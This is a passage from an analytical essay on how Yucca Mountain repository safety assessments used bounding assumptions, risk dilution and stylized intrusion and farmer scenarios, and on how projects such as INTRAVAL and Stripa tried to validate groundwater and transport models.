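A bounding value works only if the analyst knows which extreme is the harmful one. Suppose that the dose D depends on an input x that lies somewhere between a minimum and a maximum. If D rises with x over the whole range, then

D(x) ≤ D(x_max)

and a single calculation at the maximum gives the bound. The relationship does not have to be a straight line. In the 1998 model, no water dripped into the tunnels until the flow through the rock above reached 2 to 3 mm a year, and beyond that point the dripping increased nonlinearly. The highest flow still produced the most dripping, so an analyst could bound the dripping by using the highest flow.

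The difficulty arises when D rises over part of the range and falls over another, or when the harmful direction depends on the other inputs. Both the panel and the white paper warn that the worst conditions may not be obvious in strongly nonlinear systems.

The panel's criticisms of the 1998 assessment show that an assumption can be pessimistic in one part of a model and optimistic in another, although the panel does not present them this way. Assuming that iodine does not stick is pessimistic in deep rock but optimistic in irrigated farm soil, where water would then wash the iodine below the roots before crops took it up. Measurements of iodine from the Chernobyl accident showed that the upper soil held it about as strongly as it held plutonium and cesium. The 1998 modelers had assumed that iodine washes out quickly, and had allowed for only one year of irrigation before people ate the crops.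 Farms might irrigate for hundreds or thousands of years, and the contamination would build up.

A pessimistic assumption about when packages fail can also lead to an underestimate of the highest dose. In an invented example, a repository has two groups of packages, and each group gives people 0.1 mSv a year for 1,000 years after it fails. If both groups actually fail in the year 50,000, the highest dose is 0.2 mSv a year. A cautious analyst might assume that the weaker group fails in the year 10,000. The two doses then do not overlap, and the highest calculated dose is 0.1 mSv a year, half the true maximum.

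Leaving a barrier out of a calculation does not always give the worst case, because one barrier can damage another. The waste package in the 1998 design had a layer of carbon steel around a layer of corrosion-resistant alloy. Rust takes up two to three times the volume of the steel it replaces, and the panel warned that rust growing in the narrow gap between the layers could deform the inner one. A calculation that omitted the steel would miss this risk.

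Neither a hot repository nor a cooler one is clearly the worse case. According to the 1998 estimates, heat from the waste could keep liquid water off the packages for around 2,000 years, but it would alter the surrounding rock and the chemistry of the water. A cooler repository would disturb the rock less but let water in sooner. The panel called this trade-off complex and suggested that designers also consider which version would be easier to analyze.

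Defenders of bounding can answer that it is often clear whether a single process increases or reduces harm. Sticking to rock can delay a single release of technetium but cannot speed it up, and this is clear without measuring the delay. The white paper calls for developers to design tests or proofs to verify that a supposedly conservative model is conservative. They can probably do so for a process like sticking to rock, but it is much harder for a complete repository model, where the timing of one release affects how it adds to another.

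### Bounds that hold only within one concept

A range of values depends on a particular conceptual model, and its upper end may be too low if that model is wrong. Earlier assessments of Yucca Mountain assumed that water moved mainly through the pores of the rock. By 1998 the modelers had revised their infiltration model, raised the maximum infiltration rate tenfold, and begun treating fractures as the main route. This change was consistent with the discovery of fast paths through the mountain. An analyst who had used the old maximum as a bound would have chosen the most pessimistic value in the accepted range, but it would have been only a tenth of the revised maximum.

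Corrosion tests raise the same problem. By 2000 the department had estimated how fast the packages' outer alloy corrodes by testing samples at no more than 90°C in fairly dilute brines, made to resemble water from a local well. Other laboratory and theoretical work showed that concentrated brines could exist on the packages at up to 120°C. The Board told the department to establish that its test water was similar to, or worse than, the water that would touch the metal. It was not convinced that the experiments covered enough conditions to "describe, or even bound" the relevant processes near the packages.

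An analyst can repeat the bounding calculation under each rival concept and keep the worst result. This avoids deciding how probable each concept is, but it covers only concepts that somebody has proposed.

Neutralization is the defenders' better reply here. If a calculation gives the unsaturated rock no credit for delaying radionuclides, the calculated delay is the same whether water moves through the rock's pores or its fractures. The argument covers even concepts nobody has thought of, provided that the omitted barrier could not have made things worse. But rock above the tunnels also controls how much water drips onto the packages, so analysts who ignore the delay below still need a flow model for the rock above.

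The remaining barriers must also provide enough protection without the one that is removed. The hypothetical repository used earlier to illustrate the white paper's procedure met the limit without its aquifer but not without its packages. Its developer could stop arguing about the aquifer but would still have to predict how long the packages will last.

### The 2008 letter and mixed conservatism

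In its 2008 letter, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board commented on the assessment that supported the license application. The modelers had assumed that a magma intrusion would damage all 11,629 waste packages, rather than trying to predict where magma might enter the tunnels or how far it would spread. The Board thought this unrealistically conservative. But the modelers had also left localized corrosion caused by salty dust out of the dose calculation. The Board wanted a stronger technical basis for leaving it out, since the consequences could be significant if the corrosion penetrated the packages. The Board found the overall degree of conservatism "difficult to assess" because the assumptions erred in both directions.

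Caution about a very rare event, such as a magma intrusion, may not make up for an omission that affects how the repository ordinarily behaves. Suppose that the pessimistic assumption raises the dose after an intrusion from 1 mSv a year to 10. Because an intrusion is so unlikely, this adds only about 0.0015 mSv a year to the mean dose over 10,000 years. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the omitted corrosion would add 1 mSv a year. Leaving it out lowers the mean by 0.05 mSv a year, more than thirty times as much. The doses and the 5% are invented for illustration.

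The department's position was reasonable in principle, because the Board did not claim that the corrosion would occur and every assessment has to leave some processes out. But once an applicant has excluded a process, the safety argument depends on the evidence for excluding it, and pessimistic assumptions about magma do not add to that evidence.

Mixed conservatism also makes it hard to see which barrier provides the safety. If modelers treat a package as useless after its first pinhole, studying their model cannot show that narrow cracks hold waste back. Optimism can hide a barrier's importance too. The 1998 modelers assumed that the thin metal cladding around the fuel would last a very long time and gave its performance only a narrow range of uncertainty, so cladding did not rank among the most important uncertain inputs. Yet the TSPA Peer Review Panel found that the results depended on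 it considerably. The panel knew of no sound way to measure the importance of inputs in a model that combines bounding and realistic parts.

A similar gap remained in 2008. The department had not analyzed how much the drip shields reduced the dose by making the packages last longer, although in its analysis none of the shields failed before 265,000 years if nothing disturbed the repository. This gap mattered for licensing because, as Dam, McCartin and colleagues explain in *Multiple Barriers*, the department had to describe what each important barrier could do. The Board also warned that the shields might be difficult to install as designed and recommended building prototypes.

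Even when every assumption is pessimistic, the calculated dose can be hard to interpret. If five independent inputs are each set to a value with only a 5% chance of being exceeded, the chance that all five are really that bad or worse is 0.05⁵, about 3 in 10 million. A dose below the limit under those assumptions is strong evidence of compliance, as long as the model is right. But bounding doses are a poor guide for choosing between designs. Suppose design A would really give 0.01 mSv a year but has a bound of 0.1, while design B would give 0.02 and has a bound of 0.05. Anyone comparing the bounds would choose B, even though its actual dose would be twice as high.

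Defenders can accept this and use a bounding calculation for the limit and a realistic one for the design. The panel advised starting with simple analyses and refining them only where a bound made the whole repository look unduly bad. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it does not help with processes that analysts bounded because they had no realistic model of them.

### Risk dilution

Widening a range of uncertainty can lower the calculated dose, even though people often treat a wide range as the cautious choice. Specialists call this effect risk dilution. A report for the Swedish regulators, published by SKI, lists it among the methodological issues that can change the results of a risk assessment independently of how the repository performs.

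Suppose that a repository is certain to give people living nearby 1 mSv a year for 1,000 years, but nobody knows when the release will start. Every starting date in the next 10,000 years is equally likely. Someone alive in the year 5,000 will receive the dose only if the release began during the previous 1,000 years. The chance of that is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, so the mean dose in that year is 0.1 mSv. More generally, if a yearly dose d lasts L years and its start is uniform over W years, where W is at least L, then

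peak mean dose = d × L/W

| Range of possible starting dates (years) | Peak of the mean dose (mSv a year) | Highest dose in every possible future (mSv a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

With a 10,000-year range of starting dates, this repository's mean dose would meet Yucca Mountain's early limit of 0.15 mSv a year, although someone is certain to receive almost seven times the limit. If further research narrowed the range to 5,000 years, the mean dose would exceed the limit. The applicant would know more about the site but have a worse result to report, which gives them a reason not to do the research.

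One serious argument for using the mean is that, on present knowledge, a person living in the year 5,000 has only a 10% chance of receiving the dose, so 0.1 mSv fairly measures that person's risk. Uncertainty about the date also spreads the same expected harm over more generations, without reducing the total. A mean of 0.1 mSv a year over 10,000 years and a mean of 0.01 mSv a year over 100,000 years both add up to about 1,000 mSv.

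Analysts could instead average the highest dose from each simulated future. That average is 1 mSv a year in all three rows of the table, so a wider range of dates does not lower it. But it combines doses to people who live thousands of years apart, so no individual faces the risk it describes. In 1995 a panel of the National Academies judged that analysts could assess the maximum risk from events such as earthquakes if that risk depended more on whether an event happened than on when. In this example, the highest dose meets that condition but the peak of the mean doesn't.

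The 1998 assessment shows how a mean can hide a different kind of variation. Its modelers assumed that one badly made package would fail after 1,000 years and that 1.25% of all spent fuel lacked working cladding, so they simulated a release of 1.25% of an average package's contents. But the unprotected fuel would probably be concentrated in a few packages. The panel explained that the failed package would most likely release nothing at first, but that in about 1.25% of cases people would receive eighty times the reported dose.

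A wider range can lower the mean, but it can also raise it when the size of the dose is uncertain. If the dose is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 mSv a year, the mean is 1.25; if it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, the mean is 5.05. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a wide range is cautious and has to ask what evidence supports its width. When dates are uncertain, it would help if the applicant reported the highest dose in each simulated future alongside the mean, and showed whether the mean would still meet the limit if the range were half as wide.

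## Human intrusion and future lifestyles set by convention

To estimate a dose in the year 100,000, an analyst has to know whether anyone lives near Yucca Mountain at that time, where they get their water, what they eat, and whether they have drilled into the waste. Nobody can measure these things or defend a range for them, as an analyst might for the permeability of a rock. Even so, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's general repository rules of 1985 required an assessment of how often people would break into a repository and the harm that would follow. For Yucca Mountain, the agency set the assumptions itself, in what specialists call stylized scenarios.

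### The Academy panel's line between rock and people

In 1992, Congress asked a panel three questions about the Yucca Mountain repository, two of them about human intrusion. One was whether guards and other active controls could protect the repository from intrusion after closure. The other was whether science could support a prediction of the probability that people would breach it within 10,000 years. In the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), the panel answered no to both and put the long-term behavior of human society "beyond the limits of scientific analysis".

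The same panel thought that analysts could assess most of the geology for about a million years, because the site is fairly stable and they can bound how it will change. Treating geology differently from human behavior is defensible, because rocks preserve a long record and obey known physics, while there is no comparable record of what people do at the site. The two are not fully separate, though, since people who pump a lot of water also change how groundwater flows.

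Intrusion is difficult to predict because its frequency depends on what future people want, know and remember. In a draft review for the panel, von Winterfeldt (1994) listed drilling for minerals, oil and gas, unconventional mining and archaeological digs among the possible causes, and controls, markers and barriers among the countermeasures. No observation could establish the probability of intrusion, yet that probability can determine whether a repository meets the dose limit. If an intrusion would give people 1 mSv a year, a 10% chance that it has happened adds 0.1 mSv to the mean dose, which is under the early limit of 0.15 mSv, but a 20% chance adds 0.2 mSv, which exceeds it.

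The panel therefore recommended that analysts assume an intrusion, calculate its consequences without multiplying them by a frequency, and hold the result to the same risk limit as for an undisturbed repository. It reasoned that a good repository should still isolate waste acceptably after "some type of intrusion". The calculation tests how well the repository withstands damage and is not a prediction that the damage will occur.

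The panel reasoned similarly about who receives the dose. The people at highest risk in the near future are the residents downstream of the repository, but those in the far future have to be assumed. The panel recommended calculating the average risk to a "critical group", a small set of people whose location and habits expose them most, and describing the group with "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions. It wanted to protect nearly everyone without letting a few people with very unusual habits determine the outcome. The panel's chair, Robert Fri, wrote in the preface to the National Research Council report that the choice of assumptions is ultimately a policy judgment. The panel offered regulators two ways to construct the group and declined to choose between them.

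### One borehole

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human intrusion scenario* requires the Department of Energy to assume that people exploring for groundwater drill a single hole, using methods now common in the region. The drill goes through a degraded waste package and continues to the uppermost aquifer. Nobody seals the hole carefully, and natural processes gradually change it. Water can then enter the package, dissolve radionuclides and carry them down the hole to the water table, bypassing the rock that would have delayed them.

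Under another part of the rule, the department must date the borehole to the earliest time at which a package would be so degraded that drillers could go through it without noticing. This requirement rests on the assumption that drillers who hit sound metal would recognize that something was wrong and stop. Because packages last a long time in the department's model, the borehole probably falls very far in the future.

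The analysis assumes that no solid waste falls down the borehole, a condition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added after a member of the public asked for clarification. It also excludes unlikely natural events, so it does not consider a rare earthquake or magma intrusion coinciding with the drilling. It covers only one borehole. A repository could pass this test and still fail if people drilled ten, but the test can't show how likely that is because there is no basis for predicting the number of boreholes.

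The intrusion test counts only radionuclides that water carries to the aquifer, so it leaves out the drillers' exposure to waste that comes up with the drill. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), the agency decided against a dose limit for individuals when it drafted its general rules in 1982, partly because people who broke into a repository would probably receive far more than any acceptable dose. Leaving out the drillers is reasonable if the purpose is to compare repositories, because direct contact with waste would be dangerous at any of them. But passing the test does not mean that an intrusion would be harmless. The EPA (2008) amendment set different intrusion limits for different periods, as it did for the undisturbed repository.

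### The person at the well

Instead of the panel's critical group, the regulators specified one hypothetical "reasonably maximally exposed individual", the adult about 18 km from the repository whose dose the 2008 assessment calculated. This person lives above the most contaminated part of the plume and has the diet and living habits of today's residents of Amargosa Valley, the nearest farming town in the direction of flow. The department may not assume that human biology will change, although the rule covers a period more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed (about 300,000 years, according to Kessler and colleagues).

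The volume of water was set in a similar way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first proposed a community of up to 100 people on 15 to 25 farms, about the number needed to grow the range of local food that people in the valley now eat. The department would have worked out how much water such a community needs. In the final rule, the commission instead fixed the volume at 3,000 acre-feet a year because this "limits speculation on water demand".

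The rule still requires the department to model changes in climate and geology, but the ways in which people are exposed must suit arid or semi-arid conditions. The future farmer in the model may therefore get more rain than today's residents, but will not move away or grow different crops in response.

### From BIOMOVS to BIOMASS

In addition to a farmer's habits, the calculation needs a model of how radionuclides move from water into soil, crops and animals. International projects in the 1980s and 1990s tried to test such models, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission white paper reviews one of them, the Biospheric Model Validation Study (BIOMOVS). Participants ran different models on the same problems and compared the results with measurements where data existed. According to accounts of the project, far-future predictions for long-lived radionuclides are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

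A spread among models shows how much the modelers disagree, not how wrong they are, because they might all have missed the same process. But a thousandfold spread would exceed most differences between repositories. If two teams' farm models give doses that far apart for the same contaminated water, the choice of farm model may matter more than the choice of rock.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Biosphere Modelling and Assessment programme (BIOMASS), which ran from 1996 to 2001, took another approach by giving assessors a common procedure for constructing a "reference biosphere", a set of assumed living conditions and diets used to convert a release into a dose. The procedure is roughly as follows, with Yucca Mountain as an example.

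1. Assessors state the context: why they need the calculation, what result it must give, for what period, and where radionuclides enter the living environment. Here the result is a yearly dose to an adult, and the entry point is a well.
2. They identify the kind of biosphere to represent and justify the choice. They consider climate, landscape, soils and human activity, and decide whether the biosphere should stay constant or change. An irrigated desert farm would be the natural choice here.
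3. They describe that biosphere in enough detail to model it, including which plants people grow, which animals they keep, how much they irrigate, and which groups might be most exposed.
4. They turn the description into a conceptual model, often by means of a square grid. The main components, such as well water, soil, crops, livestock and people, run down the diagonal, and the other cells hold the processes that move radionuclides from one component to another. They then write equations and choose data.
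5. They calculate the doses and go back to earlier steps if the results expose a gap.

The grid makes it harder to leave out a process by accident. For example, to fill in the cell between well water and soil, the modelers of the 1998 assessment would have had to state what happens to iodine after a century of irrigation, not just one year. However, the procedure cannot show that an entry is correct, and two competent teams could still justify modeling different farms.

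Working groups under the same agency later revised the method, chiefly in the MODARIA II programme. The revision keeps the main steps but puts more emphasis on repeating them as knowledge of the site improves. Under the revised method, assessors should also connect the biosphere more closely with the rest of the safety assessment and consider how climate and landscape will change together. This suits sites such as those on the Baltic coast, where the land is still rising and seabed may become farmland. The revision makes the assumed landscape more realistic, but assessors still have to make assumptions about the people living in it.

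### How the water volume scales the dose

In symbols, the dose from the well water is

D = K × A/V

where A is the radioactivity reaching the wells in a year, V the volume of water and K the conversion factor, so halving the volume doubles the dose. At two litres a day, the person drinks 730 litres a year out of about 3.7 billion, and so takes in only about one five-millionth of the radioactivity that arrives. Crops and animal products add to this.

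In the department's 2008 application, the highest mean dose within a million years was 0.02 mSv a year. The table rescales that figure for other volumes of water, assuming that all of the dose comes from well water and that each farm accounts for 150 acre-feet. That is the rule's volume divided by 20 farms.

| Yearly volume (acre-feet) | Number of farms it would supply | Highest mean dose (mSv a year) |
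|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 200 | 0.002 |
| 3,000 (the rule) | 20 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 30 | one-fifth | 2 |

The dose reaches the limit for that period, 1 mSv a year, at 60 acre-feet. These figures probably overstate the effect of small volumes, because a small well may not capture the whole plume, and its water can never be more contaminated than the plume. For this application, the result is therefore the same with 20 farms or one. But a repository with a calculated dose of 0.5 mSv a year would pass with 20 farms, while the same arithmetic would give a single farm 10 mSv a year.

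### What a stipulated dose is good for

Kessler and colleagues defend fixing these assumptions by rule because there is no limit to the future societies people could propose. In a hearing, an opponent could always suggest a smaller community that drinks more water, and the applicant could reply with a city that filters its water. If the rule specifies one person, both sides have to argue about the waste packages and the rock, where evidence exists. Applying the same rule to two designs also makes their doses comparable.

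They add that the specified person is close to the worst case. They divide future societies into three groups, named after American television families. The "Flintstones" are hunter-gatherers who have no wells and usually die of something other than cancer. The "Jetsons" can detect radionuclides in water and avoid them. The "Waltons", who live much as rural Americans did around 1900, can drill wells and irrigate fields but can't detect contamination. A standard that protects the Waltons would "almost certainly" protect the other two groups. The committee recommends a single intrusion analysis suited to each site by the same reasoning, since only the Waltons could drill into waste without knowing it was there.

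This is a good argument about technology, but it does not determine what volume of water, V, to assume. One Walton family on an isolated well could receive a higher dose than a member of a community of 20 farms. Doses are also not fully comparable between sites if each site's rule copies local habits, as Yucca Mountain's does and as the committee recommends. A wet region with large farms could be assigned a larger V, and therefore a lower dose from the same release.

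Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the 1995 panel, thought that whether the site passed could depend on whose dose was calculated. He dissented because the panel would not choose between two options. The first, which he considered the only appropriate one, assumed a subsistence farmer living where exposure is highest. The second used the present population to estimate how likely people are to live and farm in each place. If a farmer above the plume would receive 10 mSv a year but there is only a 1% chance that anyone farms there, the second option could give a dose of 0.1 mSv a year.

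*National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (November 1995) reports that Pigford, a panel member, said the analyses shown to the panel gave doses of about 10 mSv a year, far above what regulators normally accept. He put the resulting lifetime chance of cancer at one in 30. This is consistent with the EPA estimate of 5.75 fatal cancers per 100 sieverts of dose spread over a population, which gives about one in 25 for 70 years at that rate. He also said that once the panel had seen these doses, its discussion turned to how the standard would affect the project. This is one member's account, and the chair gave his own view of the dissent in an appendix. But it points to a real danger that people who already know roughly what dose a site will give can choose the convention that lets it pass. Fixing the convention before seeing any results would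 leave them less open to this suspicion.

David Okrent (1998), an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to both sides in *Pigford, Shrader-Frechette & the NRC Report on Yucca Mountain*. He pointed out that farmers able to drill deep wells had lived near the site for less than 200 years, and that any dose to such people in 100,000 years would be "purely hypothetical", whether the rule was strict or lenient. He also noted that regulators usually look only about a century ahead for wastes containing arsenic, chromium or nickel, which never decay. He thought that the panel's most important policy choice was to judge the repository at the time of greatest risk, and that the panel had presented this choice as science.

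Defenders can concede that the dose is hypothetical and still compare the calculation to a crash test, which helps buyers choose a safer car without predicting any particular accident. However, accident records can show whether cars that do well in the test protect people on the road, and no such records will exist for repositories. Evidence can support only the conditional claim that if someone used a given well in a given way, the repository would deliver a given amount of radioactivity to it. Tests of the packages and rock bear on that claim. Regulators have to decide separately whether the assumed farmer is the right person to protect, and give reasons that the public can examine.

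## Whether experiments can tell rival models apart

If two models predict different results for the same experiment, running the experiment can show which model does better. Part of the dispute over validation is therefore the factual question of whether feasible experiments in rock and soil tell rival models apart, or whether several models usually fit the results. Much of the evidence comes from a series of joint projects that regulators and waste agencies have run since 1981.

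### From comparing codes to testing models

In the 1970s, national programs each began modeling how radionuclides move through rock at their own sites. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2020), joint projects began once countries saw the benefit of sharing experience and comparing approaches. The Swedish regulator SKI started and led the first three. INTRACOIN (1981–1986) compared computer codes for radionuclide transport, and HYDROCOIN (1984–1990) compared codes for groundwater flow and, to a lesser extent, tested models against experiments.

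According to Larsson, Pers and colleagues (2019) in *The International INTRAVAL Project*, participants in INTRACOIN were interested in validation from the start but soon found that they would have to approach it in several steps. Comparing codes with one another does not test them against the rock, and by 1986 the participants wanted a more conclusive study of the processes that would act on a repository over long periods. That study was INTRAVAL, the third project in the series.

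CHEMVAL, the European project on the chemistry of radioactive waste, followed a similar sequence. In its first stage, five codes gave reasonably similar answers. In its last stage, modelers tried to match laboratory experiments using models that link chemistry to transport. In one experiment, neptunium moved through sand from Mol in Belgium. The modelers reproduced the results by adjusting the models afterwards, not by predicting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission white paper reports that the participants could not claim to have validated these models to any extent.

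### How INTRAVAL worked

INTRAVAL ran from October 1987 to the end of 1993, in two phases. The first involved 22 organizations from 12 countries, and the second involved 23 organizations from 13. The two phases covered 18 test cases, from laboratory experiments on samples a few centimetres long to field experiments and natural analogues. For each case, a pilot group compiled the data and defined the problem, and teams of modelers then tried to reproduce the results, each using its own approach.

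The first phase concentrated on which processes were at work, and the second on the structure of the rock or soil. The organizers encouraged experimenters and modelers to work closely together so that modelers would understand the data and experimenters would learn what modelers needed. But many experiments came from existing national programs, and teams often knew the results while still adjusting their models. Only one case in the second phase allowed modelers to predict an outcome before seeing it.

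### Iodide in a clay core

For one laboratory case, experimenters at Harwell Laboratory in England measured how iodide, deuterium and tritium moved through intact clay taken from a borehole at depths of 28 to 34 m. The pieces of clay were up to a few centimetres long, and the tests lasted up to a few months. In "through-diffusion" tests the tracer crossed the sample, while in "in-diffusion" tests it soaked in and the experimenters measured how much had entered.

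In *INTRAVAL test-case 1A. Radionuclide Migration in Clay Samples by Diffusion and Advection*, Wijland and Hassanizadeh (1990) tried two conceptual models of the clay for a Dutch institute. They tried the simplest model, which treats the clay as a single network of pores, and a more complicated one, which adds matrix diffusion into a second set of pores.

SKI's *INTRAVAL Progress Report No. 5* (1990) gives the Dutch team's results. Deuterium reached 47 to 48% of the sample's volume, which agreed with the porosity measured by oven-drying the clay. Iodide reached only 14 to 24%, perhaps because it could not enter the smallest pores. The team then used these porosities, and diffusion rates from the later, steady part of the through-diffusion tests, to predict the earlier part, when concentrations were still changing. The predictions did not match the measurements. The simple model fit only when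 the modelers used a different porosity and diffusion rate for the in-diffusion tests than for the through-diffusion tests, which counts against the model because the clay was the same. With the second set of pores included in the model, the team found a preliminary single set of values that worked reasonably well for both kinds of test.

A team from Barcelona tried models with one, two and three sets of pores and concluded the opposite. It found that the simplest model could explain all the data, and that the data could not reliably determine the extra inputs the other models needed. A Japanese team, however, could not describe both kinds of test with a single porosity and diffusion rate. Differences between samples may explain part of the disagreement, since the Barcelona team assumed that one set of values applied to all its samples.

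The Barcelona team also looked for an experiment that would settle the question. It simulated a proposed experiment with one model, then tried to fit the other model to both the simulated results and the real data. If the second model fit, the experiment could not distinguish the two. Otherwise, the team swapped the models and repeated the check, because a useful experiment has to distinguish them whichever one is used for the simulation. The team tried various tracer pulses, flow rates and reservoir sizes, but none of the experiments passed both checks. The likelihood ratio described earlier would have been close to 1 whatever the result.

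### Water and tritium in the Las Cruces trench

The case with blind predictions was an experiment in desert soil near Las Cruces, New Mexico. Researchers dug a trench 26.5 m long and 6 m deep to sample the soil and follow water spreading from an irrigated strip beside it. In the main test of the second phase, they watered the strip at 1.82 cm a day for 70 days and added tritium for about two weeks of that time. Their instruments detected an increase in water within 1% of the amount applied, so measurement error can't explain much of what followed.

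Five American teams produced 14 models of this test, eight of them before seeing the results. Some models treated the soil as uniform, while the most detailed divided it into 3,621 blocks.

None of the models was clearly the best. The most detailed had the smallest total squared error for water content, but it was not consistently better at predicting how far the wet zone had moved and spread. One laboratory's models were generally better for water and a university's were generally better for tritium, although the university's modelers had not worked blind. Some participants suggested judging the models by totals, such as the amount of contaminant crossing a boundary, because these resemble the quantities that regulations limit. That is sensible for licensing, but a model chosen this way may still misrepresent the soil.

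The models also shared some errors. They were all wrong in the same direction about when water would reach depths below 4.5 m, and none accurately predicted a dry layer that ran through the soil. In one measure of how far the water had spread, the models differed less from one another than from the experiment. Larsson and colleagues take this as a sign of a common bias. Using the spread among the models to estimate the uncertainty would have underestimated it.

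One model took its inputs from an earlier irrigation test at the same trench. It predicted too much water at depth, and once the irrigation stopped, the wet zone it predicted became much more diffuse than the real one. The calibration had used only data collected while water was being added, and it did not work when the soil was draining.

Larsson and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the soil's properties may affect predictions more than the choice between conceptual models, even at this thoroughly studied site. That supports de Marsily's view that the uncertainty is mainly in the parameters and geometry. But it also means this uncertainty can hide the differences between the models, so an experiment can't show which is right.

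### Patterns in the errors

A model can fit closely on average and still have the wrong structure. The Sandia modelers therefore proposed looking at the pattern of its errors as well as their size. As Davis and colleagues explain, the modeler finds the best fit, then subtracts the model's result from each measurement. The differences, called residuals, should vary randomly if they come from measurement error. If the model has left something out, they tend to stay high for a while and then low. For example, if some tracer enters dead-end pores that the model omits, the measured concentrations will fall below the fitted curve late in the test.

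In the clay case, the Sandia team measured this with a semivariogram, which is half the average squared difference between residuals r that lie a distance h apart in the series:

γ(h) = ½ × average of [r(x + h) − r(x)]²

If the residuals are independent, γ is about the same at every distance and equals their variance. If neighbouring residuals resemble each other, γ is low at short distances and rises with distance.

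Consider two invented sets of residuals, in order of time: 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 and 2, −1, −3, 1, 3, −2. They contain the same numbers, so any score that depends only on the size of the errors will rate the two fits equally. Their variance is 5.6. For neighbouring residuals, γ is 0.8 in the first set and 5.8 in the second. The first model therefore probably has the wrong structure, while the second shows no sign of it. (Six points are too few for a real test.)

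When the Sandia team applied the test to iodide in two of the clay samples, the model failed on one and passed on the other. The INTRAVAL participants also noticed that the test does not detect a constant error. The formula uses only differences between residuals, so if every measurement were 5 units above the model's result, γ would be zero throughout and the model would pass.

### The chance of accepting a false model

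Luis and McLaughlin developed another set of statistical tests in 1992 and applied them to the Las Cruces trench. They checked whether the measurements contradicted the hypothesis that the model's error was negligible. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission white paper, they noted that their method could not give the probability of accepting a false model.

In a simplified test, a modeler rejects a model if its average residual is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A correct model will fail 5% of the time. That figure is easy to calculate because a correct model has an error of zero. But a false model can be wrong by any amount. One that is off by 3 standard errors will pass about 15% of the time, and one that is off by 1 will pass about 83% of the time. To give a single probability of accepting a false model, the modeler would have to know how likely each size of error is.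 Real models can also be wrong in ways that don't affect the average.

A regulator could respond by making the test stricter. With a cut-off of 1 unit, the model that is off by 3 would pass only about 2% of the time, but a correct model would fail 32% of the time. The white paper warns that regulators who try to avoid false models may end up rejecting good ones. Shrader-Frechette's cautious rule about errors would favor tolerating some of these wrong rejections, but it does not specify a cut-off.

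### The expert group at Stripa

The Stripa Project (1980–1992), in a research mine in Swedish granite, counted a model as validated for a given use if a group of experts found it acceptable. Investigators studied the site and designed two experiments on flow and transport. The modelers then had to predict the results without knowing them.

The experts asked whether the predictions had the right order of magnitude and a reasonable pattern, whether the modeling approach was useful for that kind of rock, and whether investigators could collect the necessary data in a reasonable time. They also documented their judgments so that others could check their reasons.

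Because the predictions were blind, they were a more severe test than was possible in most INTRAVAL cases. But "the right order of magnitude" is a loose standard for a repository. The travel times in the invented aquifers A and B differ by only an order of magnitude, yet only one meets a 10,000-year requirement. The rule also allows several incompatible models to pass, since each only has to be acceptable.

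In INTRAVAL, incompatible models did fit tracer data from the same mine. The teams made very different assumptions about the channels through which water flowed, yet most of the trends in the data appeared in all their models. None could explain why some of the tracer never reappeared. Larsson and colleagues doubt that the models could have predicted even the observations they reproduced.

### Heat, water and rock mechanics

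Hot waste makes models harder to test because several processes affect one another. Heat drives water through the clay and rock around a package and makes the rock expand, which can open or close the water's paths. DECOVALEX, a project named for the validation of such coupled models against experiments, began in October 1991. In its first stage, through the end of 1994, teams from eight countries worked on three hypothetical problems and six real experiments.

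According to the white paper, this kind of modeling was at an early stage compared with models of radionuclide transport, and too few suitable experiments existed to test it. Later stages of DECOVALEX have added more countries and large underground experiments. Today, teams in the project mainly model the same experiment and compare the results, much as they did in INTRAVAL.

FEBEX, a large-scale experiment on a heated clay barrier, produced a good result by the standards of this field. According to the Grimsel Test Site, the Swiss underground laboratory that hosted it, the model reproduced the measurements with reasonable accuracy, but complete validation is not possible in practice. About 10% of the sensors had failed after three years, so it is difficult to keep such a test going long enough to reveal slow processes.

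Tests without heat can run longer. Belgian researchers were still following a large migration test in the Boom Clay 24 years after injecting the tracer, according to *Model validation based on in situ radionuclide migration tests in Boom Clay*. That is exceptionally long for an experiment, but only 0.24% of 10,000 years.

Blind prediction is still difficult, even with more recent models. In the single-fracture test that Finsterle reviewed in 2026, comparing blind predictions with measurements revealed a failure that fitting to the data would have hidden.

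### What each side can claim

The critics can point to INTRAVAL's own conclusions. After the first phase, the participants reported that they often could not use experimental data to tell conceptual models apart. They also concluded that nobody can prove a model adequate for predicting conditions in the far future.

The critics' best example comes from tracer tests in a fracture zone at Finnsjön in Sweden. Several models fitted the tests, and most teams agreed that matrix diffusion had little or no effect because the experimenters had made the water move so fast. The teams then used their calibrated models to predict transport over a longer distance in a hypothetical version of the site. Four of the five models behaved much alike at both scales. The fifth, which included matrix diffusion and a mixing zone, gave different results. A process that hardly mattered in the experiment could therefore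 matter in the extrapolation, where no data were available to check it.

Failed predictions can be ambiguous too. At Apache Leap in Arizona, researchers let water soak into a block of fractured volcanic rock. The model correctly predicted the shape of the water uptake curve but overestimated the volume entering the fracture by a factor of 20. The researchers could not tell whether the model left out a process, such as the effect of coatings on the fracture surfaces, or whether their measurements of the fracture were wrong.

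Defenders can answer that some experiments did tell rival models apart. In a Dutch laboratory, researchers passed fresh and salt water through a column of glass beads. The standard equation for how dissolved salt spreads worked reasonably well at low concentrations, but at high concentrations it predicted much more spreading than they observed. A German team found the same thing with its own code. An alternative equation, in which spreading is not proportional to the change in concentration, fitted all the experiments. The Dutch team chose that equation after seeing the data, so its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The standard equation's failure is still strong evidence against it, because the researchers knew exactly what the column contained and had varied the salt concentration.

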